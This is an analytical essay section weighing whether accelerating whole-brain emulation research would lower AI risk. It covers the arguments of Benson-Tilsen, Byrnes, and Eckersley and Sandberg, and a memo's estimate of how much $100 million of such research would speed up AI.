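A push towards emulation would more probably shift the odds a little and leave AI built from scratch the most likely to arrive first. Each percentage point of probability that moves from AI built from scratch to emulation lowers the total risk by 0.055 points, while each point that moves to neuromorphic AI raises it by 0.1. To avoid raising the total risk, the push has to add nearly two points to emulation's chances for every point it adds to neuromorphic AI's. But if neuromorphic AI carried a 22% risk instead of 30%, the push would be worthwhile even if it helped neuromorphic AI more than twice as much as it helped emulation. The result therefore depends heavily on how much riskier neuromorphic AI would be than AI built from scratch, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

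Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation are consistent with this. He thinks the case is stronger for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI unaided, and who worries less about neuromorphic AI and the second transition. It is also stronger if emulation and AI built from scratch are likely to arrive at about the same time, because otherwise promoting emulation could hardly change which comes first.

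The calculation leaves out timing, which was the deciding factor at a two-day workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The participants' collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, even though they put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. They thought that work on emulation would bring forward superintelligent machines of some kind, and that an earlier arrival would make a good outcome less likely.

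These figures deserve little weight as forecasts. The organisers conceded that their method of collecting the estimates had many shortcomings, and it is unclear whether a partial success counted as a win. The conclusion is compatible with the 2009 poll that Salamon reported, even though that poll favoured emulation. Someone can believe that the world would be safer if emulation came first and still doubt that pushing for it would make it come first.

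### Benson-Tilsen's case against the research

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would probably be worth its risks, given how dangerous other AI is, but still opposes research aimed at making one.

1. Some features of the brain are much harder to record and model than others. A neuron's response over milliseconds, for example, is easier to capture than the changes inside it over days. Progress will therefore come piecemeal.
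2. Long before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers will have partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of its useful workings but not a whole person. Even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron would count.
3. Ability needs fewer of these pieces than decency does. A model could lack something that makes people humane and still be very capable.
4. AI developers are good at finding uses for such pieces. They could take the cortex of an emulated mouse, enlarge it many times and train it on whatever they liked.
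5. Secrecy would probably fail. The project would be large and would last for years, its staff would move to other jobs, and merely knowing that something can be done helps rivals to do it.
6. Solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would therefore be harmful, and a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

The percentages are only illustrative, since nobody can measure progress towards emulation so precisely. If a project is equally likely to stop at any point between 0% and 100%, it has a 90% chance of stopping in the harmful range and a 5% chance of getting past it. For the project to be worthwhile on average, finishing would have to do 18 times as much good as stopping partway does harm. Benson-Tilsen would presumably think even those odds too optimistic.

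Copying a brain without understanding it would escape the argument, because there would be no principles to leak. Benson-Tilsen replies that any tool able to copy a whole brain could have copied a small piece of cortex earlier. Byrnes doubts that blind copying would work. Byrnes says that simulating a chip transistor by transistor takes so much computation that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game Pong in real time that way. Running a brain would therefore require finding out which details can be left out, which is a large part of understanding it.

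A project could instead stop at a frozen emulation, without working out the brain's learning rules. This would avoid the most dangerous knowledge but give up most of the benefit, because a copy of Ruth that lasted for a minute might be only about as useful as existing language models.

The main evidence against Benson-Tilsen is that AI developers have so far taken little from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen explains that neuroscience hasn't yet produced much worth taking. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test before the harm is done. At least one company does seem interested in using such findings. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists speaks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". Benson-Tilsen accepts that such a company also weakens the case against emulation research in one respect, because if it succeeded first,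 an emulation project would have few dangerous secrets left to leak.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the wiring

Byrnes mostly agrees. If all he knew about a project was that it worked on emulation, he would guess that it was harmful. He makes an exception for research that maps connectomes, and some of these projects are among those he is most enthusiastic about.

His reason is that a wiring map reveals different things about different parts of the brain. In the cortex, it mostly records what the animal has already learned and reveals little about how it learned, much as the settings of a trained neural network reveal little about the training procedure. Scientists have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, and because its structure repeats, a map of the whole brain would add little to what they know about it. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the circuits all differ, and researchers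 have neglected most of them apart from those with an obvious medical use, such as the hunger circuits that matter for obesity. A map would help them pick out the cell groups most likely to produce compassion or loneliness, which they could then study in living animals. Byrnes would most like a map of a human brain, because human social drives may differ even from a chimpanzee's.

Understanding human social rewards might help people give an AI decent motives without making it much more capable. Engineers can separate what a system is rewarded for from how it learns to obtain the reward. To build a powerful AI they must work out the learning, but almost any reward will do. Byrnes argues that competition therefore won't produce an understanding of social rewards by itself, and that someone has to seek it deliberately. Ideally this would happen long before anyone worked out how the cortex learns.

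Benson-Tilsen is only slightly persuaded, for three reasons. First, publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build. Second, people in AI safety have often said they were accepting a little acceleration in return for a lot of safety, but the results were bad, and funders could not tell beforehand which projects would be worth it. Third, research that avoids how intelligence works may never explain what values are. Byrnes calls the second point an overreaction, arguing that the failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject them all.

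Byrnes has the better argument about the cortex specifically, because he identifies which knowledge would leak and explains why it would be of little use. It is harder to know whether the benefit would ever arrive. Byrnes imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, followed by years of analysis, but he sees a less than 50% chance that superintelligent AI is more than 20 years away. The findings would also be most useful for an AI that learned from reward as a brain does, and it is much less obvious how engineers would apply a circuit for compassion to a language model.

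### Which technologies should come first?

Some people want to use neurotechnology to change the order in which kinds of AI arrive. In the announcement for its *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), Foresight Institute asked whether faster work on emulation or brain-computer interfaces could reduce the danger from unaligned AI by ensuring that software minds derived from human brains existed first.

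Eckersley and Sandberg focused more on the order of the steps leading to emulation itself. They preferred emulation to arrive while computers were still slow, and tentatively suggested that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. If understanding comes last, many scans may already be in storage when the first emulation runs, so the initial population of emulations will be larger. Presumably this would also make it harder for copies of one person, or for one owner, to dominate.

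Byrnes reaches a similar order by another route. Suppose that complete human connectomes are already on a hard drive when someone works out how the brain learns. Emulation might then follow almost at once, so that it nearly tied with neuromorphic AI instead of trailing it by decades. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might even be a few years in which emulations were the only brain-like minds. Byrnes gives several reasons why this might fail:

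- The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might be so different from the biological way that a person's memories would not transfer cleanly.
- Developers of neuromorphic AI could fill a gap in their knowledge with an artificial part, while an emulation would need the real mechanism.
- Emulation might require information that a wiring map omits, such as which genes are active in each neuron.
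- An adult brain has spent its life controlling one particular body, and might adapt badly to another.

The second of these looks the most serious, because it gives neuromorphic AI a head start however good the scans are.

Eckersley and Sandberg's policy proposals conflict with Benson-Tilsen's concern about leaks. They tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source code for emulation, provided that people can keep the computers secure. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness might make matters worse. They thought there was some reason to expect that computers could be kept secure.

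That advice concerns a world in which emulations exist or are close. Before then, an open codebase would give any AI developer access to every partial brain emulation, and good computer security would not prevent this, because nobody would need to steal anything. A project could perhaps publish its wiring maps and its methods for testing emulations while withholding its models of learning, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it could keep them secret for long.

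### Would $100 million of research speed up AI by a day?

The 2026 memo that doubted emulations would arrive in time to help also estimates the size of the leak. It multiplies two fractions:

years gained = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (cost of the project ÷ one year's spending on relevant neuroscience)

The central values are 3% and 7%, which give 0.0021 years, or about 18 hours. The memo's full range is 0.2 to 4 days. The number of years left before human-level AI cancels out, because over a longer period neuroscience contributes more to AI in total, but $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done.

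The 3% is a judgement based partly on a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. According to the memo, neuroscience directly caused only two of them: the original neural network (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), a design widely used for images. Five had a weaker connection to neuroscience and 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The spending figure is uncertain, but this makes little difference. The memo's figures for the world's yearly spending on this kind of neuroscience range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion, which gives an answer between about six hours and about two days.

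A more serious problem is the assumption that emulation research resembles average neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen argues that it differs because it aims at the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. The memo does allow for a breakthrough, supposing a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience discovers something that brings AI forward by five years. At $1.5 billion a year, $100 million buys a 150th of a decade's research, and so about one chance in 750 of making the discovery. That brings AI forward by an average of 2.4 days. If an emulation project were 20 times as likely as other neuroscience to make the discovery, the chance would be about one in 38 and the average would be seven weeks.

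An average is also a poor summary of this risk, because the research would almost always make no difference to AI but in rare cases would leave the world with five fewer years to prepare.

The memo and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than they seem to. The memo estimates that the same $100 million would bring emulation itself forward by only about nine days, so the spending is nearly harmless largely because it would achieve so little. Benson-Tilsen's warning is about projects that make substantial progress. Schons forecasts that a human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars, and a programme of that size, aimed directly at the brain's learning rules, would be a much bigger risk than the memo's estimate suggests.

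### Have language models made the argument weaker?

The spillover argument assumes that AI developers would gain a lot from knowing how brains work. They have built today's models with very little of that knowledge, which weakens the argument in some ways. Experts disagreed about the brain's importance even before those models existed. A survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, described in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at conferences on general AI, 46% chose whole-brain emulation, but none of the respondents from among the 100 most-cited AI researchers did. If AI built from scratch reaches human level first, there will be little AI development left for findings from neuroscience to speed up.

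A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay made this point, saying that AI companies have no trouble improving their models anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that anyone who wants emulations to rescue the world must believe that a brain can do something important that the companies' models can't. That ability would exist on a computer before the project finished, and others could take it. If brains have no such advantage, it is hard to see what the emulation would be for.

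This works well against plans to make an emulation superintelligent, but less well against plans to use an emulation for its motives. A project might value Ruth's emulation for caring about people, even if the emulation was no cleverer than a language model and contained no secrets that an AI company wanted. Emulations would then be useful only in a few positions of trust, but the research would produce much less that could leak.

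The argument becomes strong again if language models stop improving. Byrnes expected in 2023 that they would level off before they transformed the world, and that brain-like learning would supply what they lacked. Their progress since then makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A government ban could have the same effect as a technical limit. If an international agreement stopped the training of larger language models, developers would have a strong reason to look for a different kind of AI, and the brain would be an obvious source of ideas. Byrnes expects researchers who work on such alternatives to sincerely describe them as the safe replacement for language models. Regulators can find a large data centre, but they would struggle to stop people from testing ideas on small models and publishing the results. Benson-Tilsen adds that emulation research would then amount to covert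 research on new AI algorithms and would gradually weaken the agreement from within. A long halt would give emulation its best chance of arriving in time, but a leak from emulation research would also do the most damage during such a halt.
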